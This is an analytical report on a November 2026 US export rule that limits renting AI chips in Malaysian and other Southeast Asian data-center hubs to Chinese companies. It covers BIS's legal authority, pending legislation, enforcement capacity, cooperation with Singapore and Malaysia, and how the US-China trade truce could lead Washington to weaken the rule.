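The November 2026 rule began hurting the hubs at once, but most of its benefits have yet to arrive. Within weeks, Nvidia stopped shipping servers to the hubs and lenders delayed loans. Operators can keep serving their existing Chinese customers until February 17, 2027. If Washington traded the rule away in January, when its truce with Beijing is due to end, the region would have gone through more than seven weeks of disruption, and Chinese labs might not have lost any of the clusters they were already using. Weak enforcement would be almost as bad, because operators that hid their Chinese customers would take business from those that obeyed.

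### What BIS has the power to control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can require a license based on what a buyer plans to do with the goods. The rule uses that power to cover rentals without regulating computing services themselves.

BIS has a strong legal case for controlling new chips. If Nvidia ships 5,000 of them to Johor knowing that ByteDance will rent them all, that is an export with a known end use. BIS also has a good argument when an operator starts renting chips it already owns to a Chinese company. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can occur even if the chips never move.

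BIS has a weaker case against an operator that was already serving ByteDance before November 19 and continues to do so, because no chips move and neither the use nor the user changes. This may explain why BIS threatens such operators with "future export restrictions", since it clearly has the power to refuse future exports.

An operator would have few ways to challenge the rule in court. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export controls from the usual requirement to take public comments first, and from the law that companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and contest that. Most affected companies also depend on BIS for their next license, which gives them a strong reason not to sue.

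### The dispute over earlier rentals

Lawyers disagree with BIS about how export controls applied before the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the controls did not bar remote access then, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about earlier deployments contestable.

Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced AI chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" covers only the company that receives the chips, an operator without a Chinese parent could buy them without a license. BIS could argue that it also covers the company that will use them, in which case a cluster ordered for a single Chinese customer may have needed a license all along. That reading would be a greater threat to Aolani, which planned to buy 36,000 chips for ByteDance, than to a cloud company that buys chips for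 many customers and later rents some to a Chinese one.

Operators can reply that BIS told the industry in 2009 that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS now describes its limits on renting as "new restrictions" and has given existing services 90 days to get a license, which would be odd if those services had been illegal for three years. The House also passed a bill in January to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that most members thought BIS lacked it. These points seem convincing for ordinary rentals but less so for clusters built to order.

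The answer matters for chips already in the region because US rules forbid anyone to use, service or finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a past sale was illegal, the operator, its repair contractor and its bank could all be at risk. BIS's May 2026 reprieve for "bona fide" operators offers some protection. But as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes it, the guidance covers only operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with" the export regulations, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. It therefore gives little assurance to a lender unsure whether a past rental to a Chinese customer was lawful.

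### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would settle most of the argument about BIS's authority. According to Wallstreetcn, the bill would amend the 2018 act to treat remote access to chips through the cloud as equivalent to exporting them. BIS could then regulate the rental without having to find a shipment or a change of use.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate has not passed it. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and the next House will have to start again.

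The bill would give BIS the power to restrict rentals, but a later administration could use that power sparingly or not at all. To stop a president from trading the restrictions away, Congress would have to write them into the law, for example by banning large rentals or requiring congressional approval for licenses.

Supporters of tighter controls have also turned to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and which often carries unrelated measures. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the bill on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

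As that headline implies, the president's view may matter more than the number of supporters. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. It had support from both parties, but Congress left it out of the previous defense bill in December 2025. The new measures could fail in the same way, which would leave the November 2026 rule entirely up to the executive branch.

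### What BIS can see and check

BIS is a small agency for this job. In recent years it has had between 500 and 600 employees. Its fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million, roughly a seventh of what Tencent was due to pay Oracle each year for chips in Southeast Asia. Congress has since increased the agency's budget. BIS also has to oversee exports of other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and its controls on Russia and Iran take up much of its time.

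In 2025, critics of US enforcement often pointed out that a single export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-center projects. Servers can be moved out of a building in an afternoon, but one officer visiting a project every week would need more than two years to check them all.

But BIS doesn't need to inspect every site. The rentals that matter most for training leading models involve tens of thousands of chips, and few operators can supply that many. Two companies held 61 percent of Malaysia's built capacity at the end of 2024. Very large clusters are also hard to hide from satellites and drones. One officer could check the ten largest clusters several times a year. Finding out who uses the chips is harder and usually takes contracts and payment records.

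BIS had reportedly begun reviewing rentals by August 2026, before it had a rule against them. The Caijing article on Wallstreetcn attributes the review to the rapid progress of Chinese models, and especially to the White House's accusation against Moonshot. Most rentals were still legal, so the review could mainly uncover false statements, diverted chips and customers under US sanctions. BIS could also use it to list operators to watch once the rule took effect.

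The rule should bring in more information through license applications. American companies don't need licenses under the country control, but according to Stan, they have to file monthly reports instead. Those reports should show BIS how many chips Oracle receives in Malaysia. To learn how many Oracle rents to ByteDance, BIS would still have to rely on the company's license application or ask for its records.

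For now, private companies are doing much of the enforcement. By halting shipments, Nvidia stopped new clusters more completely than inspectors could have, and Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote compliance with US export controls into a loan. These companies are reacting to the risk of punishment. If a year passed without BIS penalizing anyone over a large rental, they would probably become less careful, and operators that had turned Chinese customers away would doubt that it had been worthwhile.

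### Why BIS needs the hubs' investigators

American officials cannot search a warehouse in Johor or seize an operator's records in Singapore on their own authority. They depend on local customs officers and police, who need information that only the United States has. To build a smuggling case, investigators usually need both information from Nvidia about which servers it sold and to whom, and customs records showing whether those servers entered a country and left it again.

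That exchange has gone badly in the Megaspeed case. American and Singaporean officials inspected a site together in June 2025, but in November 2026 Singapore's authorities complained publicly that the US had given them little information or help. Close security partners rarely say this openly while both countries are still investigating.

Washington may have had legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and prosecutors often do not share evidence that could alert a suspect or weaken their case. But Singapore cannot charge anyone on US suspicions alone, because it has to meet its own legal standards.

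Malaysia has had a similar problem. Its trade minister asked Washington for shipping manifests and importers' names, partly to defend Malaysia against accusations of inaction, but his officials do need those names to find the right warehouses. BIS's threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion is harder to justify against a government that has asked for this information and not received it.

When foreign evidence is hard to get, BIS can fall back on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, because a listing requires showing only a risk of diversion. But the list works only against companies BIS has identified, and the owners of a small front company can register another under a new name.

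Location checks built into the chips would make American officials less dependent on the hubs in smuggling cases. They would still need help from the operator or the local authorities to find out who is renting a cluster.

### Who could change the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the 2025 trade talks with China, so his department knows what the rule might be worth in a negotiation. But companies will find it harder to undo a rule by lobbying BIS when the rule comes from the White House's security staff.

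The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed gave the administration a political reason to act. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Days before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. This pressure can fade, but support for limits on renting doesn't depend on it, because the House vote and BIS's August review both came before the scandal.

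The administration could weaken the rule without repealing it:

- **Licenses.** BIS reviews Chinese rentals case by case, so it could approve most of them. It normally keeps individual license decisions confidential, and outsiders might learn of the change only from a company or from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, disclosed the approval of more than 879,000 AI chips for China.
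- **The threshold.** BIS could raise the limit of 12 million TPP after public comments close on January 19, 2027. A tenfold increase would allow a rental the size of INF Tech's in Indonesia, but Tencent's cluster in Japan would still be five times over the limit.
- **Enforcement.** BIS could leave the text alone and announce that it won't apply it. It did this with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and took another 18 months to remove most of that rule from the regulations.

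An interim final rule can also last a long time. BIS issued its first chip controls as one in October 2022 and has built on them since. Companies can seek changes during the comment period, but the rule will not lapse when the period ends.

### The trade truce

Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on US-China talks before the two countries' trade truce ends, which she says will be on January 10, 2027. The original truce ran for a year from November 10, 2025, so her date implies that the two governments extended it by two months. If she is right, several decisions will come close together.

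| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | The current Congress ends, and the Remote Access Security Act expires unless it has become law |
| January 10 | The trade truce ends, by Garcia Herrero's account |
| January 19 | Public comments on the rule close |
| February 17 | Operators need a license to continue large rentals to existing Chinese customers |

The United States has already traded away a similar BIS rule in a trade truce with China. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed company. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Under the truce, each side suspended its measure for a year from November 10, only six weeks after the American rule took effect. China still dominates the supply of rare earths and could make the same threat again.

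Washington has also loosened chip controls during the truce. The January 2026 Federal Register notice made some sales to China itself possible, under several conditions. An administration willing to license those sales might also license rentals in Malaysia, and it could present the rental licenses as a concession while formally keeping the rule.

Beijing's public statements show little about how much it would concede in bargaining over the rule. It criticized BIS's May 2026 guidance, which lawyers regarded as more of a clarification than a new restriction (Liu 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). In July, after the accusation against Moonshot, the foreign ministry objected to the politicization of trade and technology. China objects this way to mild and severe measures alike, so retaliation would be a better sign of how much it cares. By early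 December, no Chinese countermeasure specifically targeting the November 2026 rule was publicly known, and neither government is known to have offered to bargain over it.

China has reason to want the rentals back, because they give its labs American computing power without bringing in American chips that would compete with Huawei's. Beijing has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland, so permission to buy more would be a minor concession. Permission to rent Blackwell chips in Johor could matter more to it, although Chinese planners might also accept losing the rentals because that would give companies another reason to use domestic hardware.

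A deal would hurt President Trump politically at home. Moolenaar and other supporters of the rule would accuse him of reopening a loophole he had just closed, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight. Quietly licensing a few large operators would attract less attention than repealing the rule. It could also let ByteDance keep its clusters while smaller Malaysian operators, with no Chinese customers and no influence in Washington, still waited for permission to import chips.
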